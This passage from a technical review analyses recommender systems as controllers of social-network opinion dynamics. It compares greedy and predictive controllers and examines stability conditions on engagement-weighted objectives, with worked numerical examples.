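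The steady states that a constant item can produce lie on a straight line from $l$ to $l + C$. Sprenger and colleagues describe the reachable steady states as everything between the two bounds, which is right for each person taken alone but too broad for the group. For example, holding Ana at her upper bound of 0.320 requires stance 1 and holding Carla at her lower bound of 0.716 requires stance 0, so one shared item cannot do both.

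### The engagement loss

People in this model prefer items close to their own opinion. Sprenger and colleagues measure the mismatch by the sum of squared distances,

$$\theta(x,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - u)^2,$$

and set the probability of engagement to $1-\theta$. This works for one person but not for a group. If Ana, Ben and Carla are at 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 and see an item of stance 0, the loss is 0.01 + 0.16 + 1.00 = 1.17, which makes the probability −0.17. With 20 people spread evenly over the scale, even the best possible item has a loss of about 1.7.

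Dividing $\theta$ by $n$ would make it a valid probability without changing any result below, because the same item minimises both the sum and the average. So $\theta$ is best read as a quantity for the recommender to minimise.

### The greedy controller

The simpler of the two controllers looks only at current opinions and picks the item with the lowest loss now. Sprenger and colleagues call it model-free, since it needs neither the network nor anyone's stubbornness. The derivative of $\theta$ with respect to $u$ is $-2\sum_i (x_i - u)$, which is zero when

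$$u(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i(t).$$

The greedy recommender shows the average opinion. Substituting this into the opinion equation removes the recommender altogether:

$$x(t+1) = (I-\Lambda)\Big(W + \tfrac{1}{n}\,w\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Big)x(t) + \Lambda\,x(0),$$

where $w$ is the list of weights that people give the feed and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The weight that each person gave to the feed now goes to all $n$ people in equal parts. Ana's fifth becomes one fifteenth for herself, one fifteenth for Ben and one fifteenth for Carla, whom she did not hear before. The rows of the new matrix still sum to 1, so this is a Friedkin-Johnsen network with some extra links, and the convergence result from the first section carries over.

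The extra links only slightly change these three people's opinions, which settle at 0.236, 0.447 and 0.798, compared with 0.215, 0.446 and 0.815 in the original network without a recommender. The feed's stance settles at 0.494.

### The planning controller

The greedy controller does not account for how the item it shows now changes later opinions. A controller given $A$, $B$ and $\Lambda$ can. Sprenger and colleagues state its aim as minimising the sum of losses over infinitely many steps. But wherever disagreement persists, every step adds a positive loss, so the sum is infinite whatever the feed shows and cannot be used to rank policies. Their model predictive controller solves two finite problems instead.

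1. Before it starts, it finds the steady state with the lowest loss, among those that some constant stance between 0 and 1 can maintain.
2. At each step it measures everyone's opinion and uses the model to plan the next $T$ items. The plan minimises the total loss over those $T$ steps and must end exactly at the steady state from step 1.
3. It shows the first item of the plan and discards the rest.
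4. It measures opinions again and makes a new plan.

The fixed endpoint stops the controller from collecting engagement early and leaving opinions in a poor state just beyond its horizon. But if the horizon is short, there may be no plan that reaches the endpoint, and the convergence theorem assumes that an initial plan exists.

When the equations are linear and the cost is squared, engineers usually use a ready-made formula, the linear quadratic regulator. Sprenger and colleagues reject it because it may produce stances below 0 or above 1, and clipping them to that range would no longer give the best result.

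### Two people and one feed

Two people are enough to show how the controllers differ. Emil has an opinion of 0 and never changes it. Dora starts at 0.8, has a stubbornness of 0.1, and divides her attention equally between her own present opinion and the feed:

$$x(t+1) = 0.9\,\big(0.5\,x(t) + 0.5\,u(t)\big) + 0.08.$$

She doesn't listen to Emil. Without the recommender, she would give all her attention to her own opinion and stay at 0.8. Her reachability bounds are 0.145 and 0.964.

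The greedy controller shows the average of the two, which is half of Dora's opinion. Her opinion settles at 0.246, the solution of $x = 0.45x + 0.225x + 0.08$. The planner chooses the constant stance that minimises $(x-u)^2 + u^2$ when $x = 0.145 + 0.818u$. That stance is 0.026, and it brings her opinion to 0.166. The table compares the two controllers from the start, assuming the planner has a long horizon.

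| | Greedy: Dora's opinion | Greedy: item | Greedy: loss | Planning: Dora's opinion | Planning: item | Planning: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.800 | 0.266 | 0.356 |
| Second item | 0.620 | 0.310 | 0.192 | 0.560 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| Third item | 0.499 | 0.249 | 0.124 | 0.411 | 0.118 | 0.099 |
| Long run | 0.246 | 0.123 | 0.030 | 0.166 | 0.026 | 0.020 |

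The planner takes a larger loss on the first item to move Dora sooner. By the third item its total loss is slightly lower than the greedy controller's, and in the long run its loss per item is about a third lower. A planner with a four-step horizon could not operate here, because even showing stance 0 four times would only bring Dora down to 0.172, still above the required endpoint.

But Dora moves because she has to share an item with Emil, and most of that movement happens even without planning. The greedy controller, which doesn't account for its effect on her, moves her 0.554, and planning adds another 0.080. If the platform could send each of them a separate item, it would show Emil 0 and Dora 0.8, the loss would be zero, and neither would change their mind.

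### When planning makes no difference

Raising the stance slightly changes the gap between person $i$'s long-run opinion and the item in proportion to $C_i - 1$. At the best steady state these changes must cancel out, which gives

$$u^* = \frac{\sum_i (1-C_i)\,x_i^*}{\sum_i (1-C_i)}.$$

So the planner also ends up showing an average of people's opinions, but it weights each opinion by how hard that person is to move. Emil's weight is 1 and Dora's is 0.18. An immovable person's opinion counts most because the planner can only close the gap by moving the item toward him, whereas the feed can bring a responsive person closer to the item. Both averages lie within the range of opinions, which is why, as Sprenger and colleagues show, neither controller's steady state leaves anyone outside the range of the group's initial opinions.

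The two controllers therefore reach the same steady state when the plain and weighted averages agree, that is, when responsiveness is uncorrelated with opinion at the greedy steady state. This holds for Ana, Ben and Carla because all three are equally responsive, so the planner settles on the same 0.494. It also holds when everyone starts with the same opinion. If the more responsive people lie above the average, as Dora does, the planner lowers the item's stance to bring them down to the others.

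Sprenger and colleagues published a different condition, which is wrong. They claim that the steady states coincide if the list of initial opinions is orthogonal to a list of the feed's effects on each person, meaning that the products of matching entries add up to zero. Suppose Emil is fixed at 1, so the feed has no effect on him, and Dora starts at 0. The products add up to zero, but the greedy controller takes Dora to 0.692 and the planner takes her to 0.792. Sprenger and colleagues correctly find the direction in which the two steady states can differ, but then treat it as a test of which initial opinions make the difference disappear.

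### Simulated networks of 20 users

To test how much planning helps in general, Sprenger and colleagues simulated 1,000 networks of 20 users with random weights and random initial opinions. They divided the networks into four equal groups, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the possible links between users. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the planner looked 50 steps ahead.

The planner's cost was lower in every trial, but only slightly, and its advantage was greatest in the sparser networks. It also had a perfect model, and Sprenger and colleagues expect it would do worse than the greedy rule with realistic knowledge. In *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise between the two, a controller that accounts for the network but needs only click data.

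The recommender usually changed opinions very little, but it occasionally changed them a lot. In the sparsest networks, the average user ended 0.5% away from where they would have settled without a recommender. The largest shift was over 92.5% under the planner and 91.6% under the greedy controller. Shifts were much smaller in denser networks, probably because the feed is a smaller part of what people hear when they have more contacts. Another likely reason is that people who hear nearly everyone already hold opinions close to the average, which is what the greedy feed shows. Sprenger and colleagues note that online networks are often dense locally and sparse overall, so neither the sparsest nor the densest networks in their range describe online networks well.

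Each percentage is the change in a user's opinion divided by the opinion at which she would otherwise have settled, so the same shift gives a larger percentage for a user who would have settled nearer 0. A move from 0.020 to 0.038 counts as 90%, while a move of the same size from 0.800 counts as about 2%. If the scale were reversed, so that 0 meant agreement and 1 disagreement, the first user would move from 0.980 to 0.962, which is also about 2%. The 92.5% may therefore describe a moderate whose opinion the feed changed greatly or someone near 0 who hardly moved. The model does allow the first kind of case, since the greedy controller shifts Dora by 69% on this measure.

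Comparing the network with and without the recommender also requires the modeller to reassign the attention people gave the feed, and the result depends on where it goes. Here, Dora's went back to her own opinion, and Ana's went back to her own opinion and Ben's. Having the recommender show stance 0 isn't equivalent to removing it, because that would pull everyone's opinions down.

### A stubborn radical

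Sprenger and colleagues also built a network in which planning does matter. Five of its six users begin with opinions between 0.59 and 0.83 and have very low stubbornness (0.001 to 0.092). The sixth has an opinion of 0 and never changes it. The other five ignore this user completely, which the researchers explain as moderates refusing to listen to an extremist.

Both controllers pulled the five towards the radical, for the same reason as with Dora and Emil. The recommender needs one item that suits everybody, and because the radical won't move, it has to move the others. Its objective doesn't refer to radicalism, so a stubborn moderate would attract flexible extremists in the same way. The planner's steady-state cost was 57% lower than the greedy controller's, and the average shift in opinions it caused was 24.9% greater.

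Although the five users refuse to listen to the radical, the recommender still exposes them to the radical's opinion. Under the greedy rule, the feed shows the average of all six opinions, so a sixth of the attention the five users give to the feed goes to the radical.

How serious this is depends on how stubborn the others are. Dora's equation gives the following results for different levels of stubbornness, all with the same initial opinion of 0.8.

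| Dora's stubbornness | Greedy | Planning | Reduction in loss from planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0.246 | 0.166 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 4% |

At a stubbornness of 0.5 she keeps most of her initial opinion, and planning is hardly worthwhile. The radical example is near the top of the table. Sprenger and colleagues chose its numbers to highlight the difference between the controllers. They add that a real platform would struggle to infer who is that stubborn. This difficulty protects people from the extra shift that planning causes, but not from the greedy controller, which doesn't need that information.

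### Two click rules for the same person

All of this assumes that people engage most with items close to their own opinion. The rule that Rossi and colleagues used, as the previous section noted, instead favours the most extreme item on a person's side. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two rules for one person are

$$\text{distance: } 1-(x-u)^2, \qquad \text{extremity: } \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2x-1)(2u-1).$$

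For Dora at 0.8, the best item is 0.8 under the distance rule and 1 under the extremity rule. The next table shows what happens when a greedy feed can choose any stance, first with Dora as its only user and then with Emil, fixed at 0, receiving the same item as Dora.

| | Distance rule | Extremity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dora alone: item | 0.800 | 1 |
| Dora alone: long-run opinion | 0.800 | 0.964 |
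| With Emil: long-run item | 0.123 | 0 |
| With Emil: Dora's long-run opinion | 0.246 | 0.145 |

The extremity rule takes Dora to one of her reachability bounds in both cases. The rule is linear in $u$, so the best stance is always at one end of the scale unless the average opinion is exactly 0.5. Choosing this rule therefore almost guarantees extreme recommendations, whatever the network. The squared distance, by contrast, has its minimum inside the range of opinions, so the feed also stays within that range.

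Both papers justify their rules by confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer what agrees with one's existing views. That description is too loose a basis for choosing between the rules, because it doesn't specify whether a moderate supporter prefers a moderate item or a fervent one.

Under the distance rule, the personalised feed in the first column is harmless only if an item at exactly 0.8 is available whenever Dora wants one. Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, extend Sprenger and colleagues' model so that each user is shown separate items, made by a limited number of creators who adapt to their audiences. Suppose there are only two creators, at 0.3 and 0.7, and four users, at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Each user sees the nearer creator and moves a fifth of the way towards it. Their opinions become 0.14, 0.38, 0.62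 and 0.86. The two in the middle have moved apart, even though every user saw the closest available match. If each creator then drifts towards the average of their own audience, the two camps become more firmly established.

Schüepp and colleagues show that a recommender which greedily maximises satisfaction, measured by closeness, makes creators form clusters. Their alternative chooses items using each user's social network, and a setting $d$ determines how many links away it searches. A higher $d$ gives fewer clusters but lower satisfaction.

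### Changes that a survey would miss

When the stance of a shared item rises, everyone's opinion moves in the same direction, so the average opinion changes too. Personalised items can move people in opposite directions, and the effects on the average may cancel. They cancel completely in the case from Lanzetti and colleagues in the previous section, where users have no stubbornness.

Stubbornness makes the comparison more revealing. In their model a user who starts at $x_0$ and always sees an item of stance $u_0$ settles at

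$$\eta\,x_0 + (1-\eta)\,u_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the share of her long-run opinion that comes from her initial one. Suppose that initial opinions and items follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The final opinions then have a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{\eta^2+(1-\eta)^2}$, and the typical individual change, measured as a root mean square, is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-\eta)\,\sigma$.

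The first formula gives the same result for $\eta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the spread of opinions falls to 0.181 in both populations, but the typical individual change is 0.255 for $\eta = 0.1$ and 0.028 for $\eta = 0.9$. Two rounds of anonymous polling could not show whether the feed had changed individual opinions a lot or very little, but a panel survey could, because it asks the same people twice.

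The cancellation also depends on how long each user keeps the same item. Lanzetti and colleagues also solved the opposite case, in which every user gets a new random item at each step. For users with no stubbornness who keep 80% of their present opinion each time, the final spread of opinions is a third of the spread of the items, regardless of the initial spread of opinions. This is because each user averages over many items instead of following one, and the narrowing would be visible in any poll.

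Lanzetti and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated feeds that respond to users, but they scaled each kind of change by its own maximum. We can therefore compare where the two effects peak, but we can't tell from this result whether the change in distribution was small in absolute terms.

They also left out conversations between users, arguing that if people in such a population influence one another, they do so through the recommender. Sprenger and colleagues' greedy controller is a clear example, since users who pay attention to the feed are in effect paying attention to everybody. When people do talk, a change in opinion can reach those whom the feed does not move directly. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a simulation of 10,000 people who all hear one another equally, each with a fixed personal recommendation. Initial opinions were spread evenly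 from −1 to 1, while the recommendations came from a bell curve centred on zero. The distribution of opinions moved substantially towards that of the recommendations. This is compatible with Lanzetti and colleagues' result, which requires the two distributions to match from the start.

A designer who wants to limit a feed's influence has to decide which kind of change in opinions to penalise. A penalty on polarisation, measured by the spread of opinions, would not distinguish between the populations with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$. The objective in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* includes such a penalty, but it also includes a penalty on large deviations from the opinions people would hold without the recommender, and this second penalty would distinguish between them.

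## Checking whether the platform's objective has a stable solution

Sprenger and colleagues' stated objective, an infinite sum of losses, could not be used to rank policies wherever disagreement persisted. Simone Mariano and Paolo Frasca study a more basic risk, which is that a platform's reasonable-looking objective can have no best policy, or one that pushes opinions ever further from zero. They published three papers on this in 2026. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (March) gives a test for the weights in the objective. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (July) classifies what can go wrong when the weights fail the test. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (September) designs controllers for objectives that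 pass.

### Several topics in continuous time

Time runs continuously in these papers, so the model gives the speed at which each opinion changes. If $x_{ik}$ is user $i$'s opinion on topic $k$, then

$$\frac{dx_{ik}}{dt} = \sum_j \gamma_{ij}(x_{jk}-x_{ik}) + a_i(b_{ik}-x_{ik}) + (u_{ik}-x_{ik}) + \Big(\sum_h c_{kh}x_{ih}-x_{ik}\Big).$$

The first of the four terms draws the user towards her neighbours. The second draws her towards her inner belief $b_{ik}$ with strength $a_i$, which represents her stubbornness. The third draws her towards the recommended item $u_{ik}$, and the fourth towards a mixture of her own opinions on all the topics. In the September paper's simulation, the mixture for the first of three topics is 0.7 times the first opinion plus 0.2 times the second and 0.1 times the third. The fourth term draws a user with opinions 0.5, 0 and −0.5 towards 0.30 on the first topic.

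Zero is the neutral opinion. Every user gives the item a weight of 1, so differences in how far the feed can move them come only from their inner beliefs, anchors and neighbours.

Removing the recommender removes the third term. For one user with one topic, an anchor of 1 and an inner belief of 0, the equation is $dx/dt = -2x+u$ with the recommender and $dx/dt = -x$ without it.

### What the objective rewards and penalises

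The platform pays a running cost and tries to minimise its total over an infinite future. For each user and topic, the March paper adds up four terms:

$$-w\,xu \;+\; q_P\,x^2 \;+\; q_D\,(x-x^{eq})^2 \;+\; r\,u^2.$$

The first term in the platform's objective rewards engagement, which is high when the item and the user's opinion are both far from zero on the same side. Three other terms penalise polarisation, departure from the opinion $x^{eq}$ that the user would hold without the recommender, and exposure to strong items. A fifth term penalises differences between the items that neighbours receive.

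Polarisation here means squared distance from zero, so two users who agree at 0.8 count as highly polarised, while two who disagree at 0.1 and −0.1 count as barely polarised. The exposure term likewise penalises extreme items and doesn't count how many items a user sees.

Engagement follows the same product rule as in the single-user loop. Sprenger and colleagues' squared distance is a special case of the whole cost, with an engagement weight of 2 and both penalty weights equal to 1, since $(x-u)^2 = x^2+u^2-2xu$.

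### Linear-quadratic control with one user

Mariano and Frasca use linear-quadratic control, the method Sprenger and colleagues rejected, which applies to linear equations and squared costs. When the cost is well behaved, the best input is proportional to the state, and solving an algebraic equation called the Riccati equation gives the proportion.

The user with $dx/dt=-2x+u$ has an uncontrolled opinion of 0, so the polarisation and deviation penalties both multiply $x^2$. If their weights add up to 9 and the exposure weight is 1, the running cost is $9x^2+u^2-wxu$.

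Doubling her starting opinion doubles every later opinion and item under a proportional rule, and so quadruples the total cost. The lowest possible total from opinion $x$ must then have the form $Px^2$ for some number $P$. As time passes, the platform pays the running cost while the remaining cost changes at the rate $2Px(-2x+u)$. Under the best policy these two cancel, and no other item makes their sum smaller. The item that minimises the sum is $u=(w/2-P)x$. Putting it back into the sum and setting the result to zero gives the Riccati equation,

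$$P^2+(4-w)P+\frac{w^2}{4}-9=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\frac w2-2\pm\sqrt{13-2w}.$$

With the plus sign, the policy and the resulting motion are

$$u=\big(2-\sqrt{13-2w}\big)x, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=-\sqrt{13-2w}\;x.$$

At $w=2$ the roots are 2 and −4. The running cost is never negative at this weight, so the total can't be negative, which rules out −4 and leaves $P=2$. The best policy is $u=-x$, which shows the user items on the opposite side of the issue. Her opinion returns to zero at rate 3, three times as fast as without a feed. At $w=5$ the best policy is $u\approx0.27x$, which shows her a milder version of her own view, and the rate falls to 1.73.

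The quantity under the square root also determines the cost of holding her opinion steady. To hold it at $x$, the feed must show $2x$, at a cost of $9x^2+4x^2-2wx^2=(13-2w)x^2$ per unit of time.

### The engagement-weight condition

The March paper's test comes from completing the square. For this user,

$$9x^2+u^2-wxu=\Big(u-\frac w2x\Big)^2+\Big(9-\frac{w^2}{4}\Big)x^2.$$

The feed can make the first part zero by showing $wx/2$. The second part is then the only limit on the feed, and its coefficient is positive when $w<6$.

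The same step works for many users and topics. The engagement, polarisation, deviation and exposure terms treat each user and topic separately, and the penalty on differences between neighbours is never negative, so leaving it out can only lower the cost. Each remaining piece is positive if its two opinion penalties together exceed $w^2/4r$. To guarantee this for every user and topic at once, take the worst value of each weight:

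$$\min q_D+\min q_P \;>\; \frac{(\max w)^2}{4\,\min r}.$$

When this condition holds, standard theory guarantees a single best policy that is stable. The condition depends only on weights the platform chooses, so a designer can check it without knowing anything about the users or their network.

That convenience makes the test stricter than it needs to be, for two reasons. First, it combines the worst weights of different users. Suppose one user has an opinion penalty of 9 and an engagement weight of 5, another has 2 for both, and each has an exposure weight of 1. Each user passes alone, since 9 exceeds 6.25 and 2 exceeds 1, but they fail together because the test compares the second user's penalty of 2 with the first user's 6.25. The March paper also gives an exact check for positive cost, which compares each user's own weights when there is no neighbour penalty.

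Second, even a cost that can go negative may have a stable optimum, because people's own anchors pull their opinions back. Suppose the opinion penalty on the user in the example is 1 instead of 9, with an engagement weight of 2.2. She fails the test, since 1 is less than 1.21. But holding her opinion away from zero would still add $0.6x^2$ to the cost per unit of time, and under the best policy, $u\approx1.23x$, her opinion returns to zero at rate 0.77. *Turnpike Properties for Exploratory Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control with Indefinite Cost Functionals* (2026), a paper on general control theory, contains a similar one-variable example in which completing the square leaves a coefficient of −3, but the Riccati equation still has a solution.

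The July paper adds a penalty $c(u-x)^2$ on mismatch between the item and the user's present opinion. With it, the condition becomes

$$\min q_D+\min q_P+\min c \;>\; \frac{(\max w+2\max c)^2}{4(\min r+\min c)}.$$

At $w=6$, the user with the penalty of 9 just fails the check, but adding a mismatch weight of 1 makes the objective pass, because 10 exceeds 64/8. With one user, a mismatch penalty helps only when the engagement weight is less than the sum of the opinion and exposure penalties, which is 10 here.

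### Crossing the threshold

At $w=6$ the cost is $(u-3x)^2$. Showing $u=3x$ keeps the cost at zero, the lowest possible value. But then $dx/dt=x$, so an opinion that starts at 0.1 passes 1 after 2.3 units of time and keeps growing.

The Riccati equation now has the roots 0 and 2. The root 0 gives the free policy, $u=3x$. The root 2 gives $u=x$, which brings the opinion back to zero at a total cost of twice its initial square. The right root depends on whether the problem is free-endpoint, where the state may end up anywhere, or fixed-endpoint, where it has to approach a given value. The platform's objective by itself is a free-endpoint problem, so its solution is $u=3x$.

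| Engagement weight | Best policy | What the opinion does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $u=-x$ | returns to zero at rate 3 |
| 4.5 | $u=0$ | returns at rate 2 |
| 5 | $u=0.27x$ | returns at rate 1.73 |
| 5.9 | $u=0.90x$ | returns at rate 1.10 |
| 6 | $u=3x$ | grows at rate 1 |

The change is abrupt. Just below the threshold, opinions still return to zero slightly faster than they would without a feed, so a platform that raised the engagement weight gradually and monitored the speed of recovery would get little warning. Above the threshold of 6, the reward under the policy $u=wx/2$ increases as the opinion grows, and the total cost falls without limit.

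### Optimal policies that are unstable

The case $w=6$ is of a type that Mariano and Frasca describe as semidefinite. The cost is never negative, but it does not penalize an opinion when the item tracks it in the right proportion. They also construct cases in which the cost can be negative and a best policy exists but is unstable.

One of these has two linked topics. With one choice of parameters, the cost of the first topic is $(u_1-2.5x_1)^2$, which is zero when the feed shows 2.5 times the user's opinion. The second topic offers a small net reward, which the best policy collects while letting the user's opinion on it return to zero. The first opinion follows $dx_1/dt=0.5x_1+0.25x_2$ and generally grows without limit. The optimisation still has a definite answer, so a designer who checked only that the solver had found an optimum would miss this growth.

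Conversation between users doesn't necessarily prevent instability. In another example, ten users all influence one another equally. The differences between their opinions on the first topic stay bounded, but their average opinion grows at rate 0.5. The network limits disagreement while the feed moves everyone's opinion in the same direction, so a measure of polarisation based on disagreement would not detect the instability.

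### A best value that no policy attains

A different example from the July paper has a finite best value that no policy reaches. It has one user with an anchor of 2, inner beliefs of 0 and two topics that don't affect each other. Both opinions follow $dx/dt=-3x+u$. On the second topic the cost is $(u-2x)^2$. Showing $u=2x$ makes this cost zero and the opinion still returns to zero, so the second topic doesn't cause the problem.

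On the first topic the running cost is $3x^2+u^2-4xu$. The rate of change of $x^2$ is $2x(-3x+u)$, and with this we can rewrite the cost as

$$3x^2+u^2-4xu=(u-3x)^2+\frac{d}{dt}\,x^2.$$

Adding it up from time 0 to time $T$ gives

$$\text{total cost}=x(T)^2-x(0)^2+\int_0^T(u-3x)^2\,dt.$$

The first and last terms can't be negative, so the total is never below $-x(0)^2$. To reach that value, the feed would have to show exactly $3x$ at all times and the opinion would have to fall to zero. But an item of $3x$ balances the user's own pull, so her opinion never moves.

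Under the rule $u=(3-\varepsilon)x$, the opinion decays at rate $\varepsilon$ and the total cost is $(-1+\varepsilon/2)\,x(0)^2$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks toward zero, the cost gets arbitrarily close to the lower bound of $-x(0)^2$, which is −0.09 for a user who starts at 0.3.

| Rule | Time for the opinion to halve | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $u=2x$ | 0.69 | −0.0450 |
| $u=2.9x$ | 6.9 | −0.0855 |
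| $u=2.99x$ | 69 | −0.0896 |
| $u=3x$ | never | 0 |

The platform gets its reward by letting her opinion fall. The reward is larger the more slowly her opinion falls, but it is zero if the platform never lets it fall. All the opinions and items in the table lie between 0 and 0.9, so limits on either would not remove the problem.

This failure is less serious than instability. The third rule comes within half a percent of the bound and is stable. Discounting future costs at any positive rate would also make the optimum attainable, because waiting would then be penalised. The danger in practice is that more exact optimisation pushes the feed towards holding users almost permanently at their current opinions.

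An example in the March paper that should have shown the same failure shows a worse one. It is equivalent to the earlier user at $w=6$ with an opinion penalty of 8 instead of 9. The running cost is $(u-3x)^2-x^2$, so if the platform shows $3x$, the opinion grows and the total cost falls without limit. The March paper treats the existence of a certain solution of the Riccati equation as enough for a finite best value. Vukosavljev, Schoellig and Broucke (2019), in *The regular indefinite linear quadratic optimal control problem*, state the underlying theorem with the further requirement that, for a free endpoint, the equation's smallest solution must not be positive in any direction. The March example does not meet this requirement.

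### When the constant correction fails

So far the inner beliefs have been zero. When they are not zero, the best rule usually needs a constant as well as a multiple of the opinion, and the July paper shows that a suitable constant may not exist.

The deviation penalty $q_D(x-x^{eq})^2$ contains a squared part, $q_Dx^2$, and a linear part, $-2q_Dx^{eq}x$. In the July example, the engagement reward cancels all the squared penalties on the first topic when the item is twice the opinion. That item also keeps the opinion fixed, apart from the constant pull of the inner belief. Only the linear part remains, and it rewards movement beyond $x^{eq}$ as much as movement towards it. The equation for the constant becomes $0\times(\text{constant})+\kappa=0$ with $\kappa\neq 0$, so it has no solution.

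This shows only that no controller made of a constant plus a multiple of the opinion satisfies the stationary optimality equation. But a more elaborate controller wouldn't solve the problem either, because the platform can always lower its steady cost by moving the opinion further.

### A stable solution can still be an extreme one

When an objective passes the test, the September paper splits the design into two simpler problems. The first finds the steady state with the lowest cost. The second uses ordinary linear-quadratic control to bring opinions to that state.

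The first step shows what the test leaves out. Give the user in the example an inner belief of 0.2, so that $dx/dt=-2x+u+0.2$ and her uncontrolled opinion is 0.2. Split the penalty of 9 into 8 for deviation and 1 for polarisation. Holding her at $x$ requires an item of $2x-0.2$. Putting this into the cost and minimising gives

$$x^*=\frac{0.2\,(20-w)}{2\,(13-2w)}.$$

| Engagement weight | Steady opinion | Steady item |
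|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5.9 | 1.18 | 2.15 |

All four weights pass this check. At $w=5$ the opinion settles stably at 2.5 times her inner belief, even though eight of the nine units of penalty are on deviation. At $w=5.9$ both the opinion and the item fall outside any scale that ends at 1.

The second step then gives the rule around that point. At $w=5$ it is $u=0.80+0.27(x-0.50)$, with the same multiple as before.

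### Controllers restricted to local information

In a network, the ordinary solution generally makes each person's recommendation depend on everyone's opinions. This is impractical for a large platform, so the September paper lets the designer specify whose opinions each recommendation may use.

Finding the best controller under such a restriction is hard because the average of two acceptable controllers may not be acceptable, and a search can get stuck at a poor solution. Mariano and Frasca instead use two convex problems, which standard software can solve. One minimises a guaranteed upper limit on the cost of reaching the steady state from any starting point. The other limits the average cost over a chosen set of starting directions. Each problem produces a stable controller when it has a solution, but not necessarily the best one under the restriction.

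They also divide the stability check among overlapping groups of users. Each group checks an inequality built from its own share of the network, and the shares add up to the inequality for the whole. If every group passes, so does the whole network. If one fails, the result is inconclusive, because a sum can be negative even when one of its parts isn't.

The steady state, by contrast, can be divided among groups without loss, provided they agree on the opinions they share. This may require communication beyond the network's existing links, because two groups that never interact directly still have to coordinate if both influence a third.

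The simulation has 20 users, three topics and three groups, of 6, 6 and 8 users. The first and third groups interact only through the second, and the restricted controllers may not use opinions from one of them to choose items for the other. This restriction is mild because it forbids only 96 of the 400 possible dependencies between users. Items for the second group may still depend on all users' opinions.

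The unrestricted controller and both restricted ones reach the same steady state because Mariano and Frasca chose the constant in each rule to make them do so. The controllers differ in how they get there, and the unrestricted one has the lowest total transient cost by construction. The objective's engagement weight is 0.6, far below the maximum of almost 2.9 that the July condition would allow with the other weights unchanged. The simulation therefore gives little evidence of how local controllers perform when the engagement weight is close to its limit.

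### What unbounded opinions can mean

Real opinions and items don't go to infinity, so the model's runaway growth needs interpretation. One source of the growth is the linear pull, which makes an item at 100 draw a user near zero a hundred times as hard as an item at 1. Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020), in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*, object to this feature of averaging models in general, since it makes people most strongly attracted to those they disagree with most. In their alternative, influence levels off as opinions become more extreme. *Behavior of Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics over Large Networks* (2026) uses a later model of this kind to show that once people pay enough attention to one another, the neutral opinion becomes unstable and new steady opinions appear on either side of it. On this reading, "unbounded" means that opinions leave the neighbourhood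 of zero, and a more realistic model has to determine where they stop.

Another reading treats $x$ as an underlying inclination with no natural limit. Jiang and colleagues treat interest in an item this way, and convert it into a click probability with an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. They say their results also hold for interests confined to a bounded open interval. But this reading doesn't fit Mariano and Frasca's objective, in which the engagement reward grows with the product of opinion and item. If engagement means clicks, the reward has to level off, and the problem is no longer quadratic.

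The simplest fix is to limit items to stances between −1 and 1. For the earlier user with an inner belief of 0 and an opinion penalty of 9, now starting at 0.1, even constant exposure to stance 1 can't raise her opinion above 0.5. At $w=6$, a feed that follows $u=3x$ until it reaches the limit pushes her towards 0.5, where it incurs a loss of 0.25 per unit of time forever. The best policy under the limit is $u=x$, which returns her to zero with a total loss of 0.02. Clipping the unconstrained solution therefore gives the wrong policy, as Sprenger and colleagues warned.

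With the limit in place, returning her opinion to zero remains best until $w$ reaches 6.5. Above that value, holding her opinion away from zero earns a net reward. At $w=7$, the policy with the lowest long-run average cost always shows her stance 1, the most extreme item available, and keeps her opinion at 0.5. This policy replaces the runaway solution.

The limit can also affect objectives that pass the test. With an inner belief of 0.2, the best steady item reaches 1 at an engagement weight of about 5.3. From there up to 6, the objective passes the test, but the feed still shows its most extreme item in the best steady state. A designer who wants to avoid extreme content therefore has to compute the steady state under realistic limits as well as check the weights.

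Mariano and Frasca list the absence of such limits as a limitation of their work, along with the linear model of people, the quadratic costs and the lack of a finite catalogue of items. They also assume that the network, the anchors and the links between topics are fixed, and that the platform knows them and observes every opinion. The test on the weights doesn't require this information, but the controllers do, and a real platform would have to estimate it from sparse and noisy data.

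## Controllers that learn from clicks and ratings

The network controllers described so far all measure opinions directly, and most also require data on who influences whom. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (preprint 2024; version published in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, 2025) designed one for a platform that can't measure opinions directly and doesn't know the influence network or the rule that determines its users' clicks. Their controller uses online feedback optimisation. Unlike predictive control, which plans ahead with a model, this method adjusts recommendations in small steps, using measurements to estimate which direction will lower the cost function.

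### The cost and its slope

Opinions $x_i$ and stances $p_i$ run from −1 to 1, and each user receives her own item. The cost is

$$\varphi = -\sum_i g_i(p_i,x_i) + \rho \sum_i s(x_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the probability that user $i$ clicks. The polarisation penalty $s$ is zero inside a band of moderate opinions and equals the squared distance from the band outside it. If the band shrinks to the single point 0, the penalty is $x_i^2$. So polarisation again means extremity rather than disagreement, and $\rho$ sets how many clicks the platform will give up to reduce it. The controller looks for the items that minimise this cost once opinions have settled.

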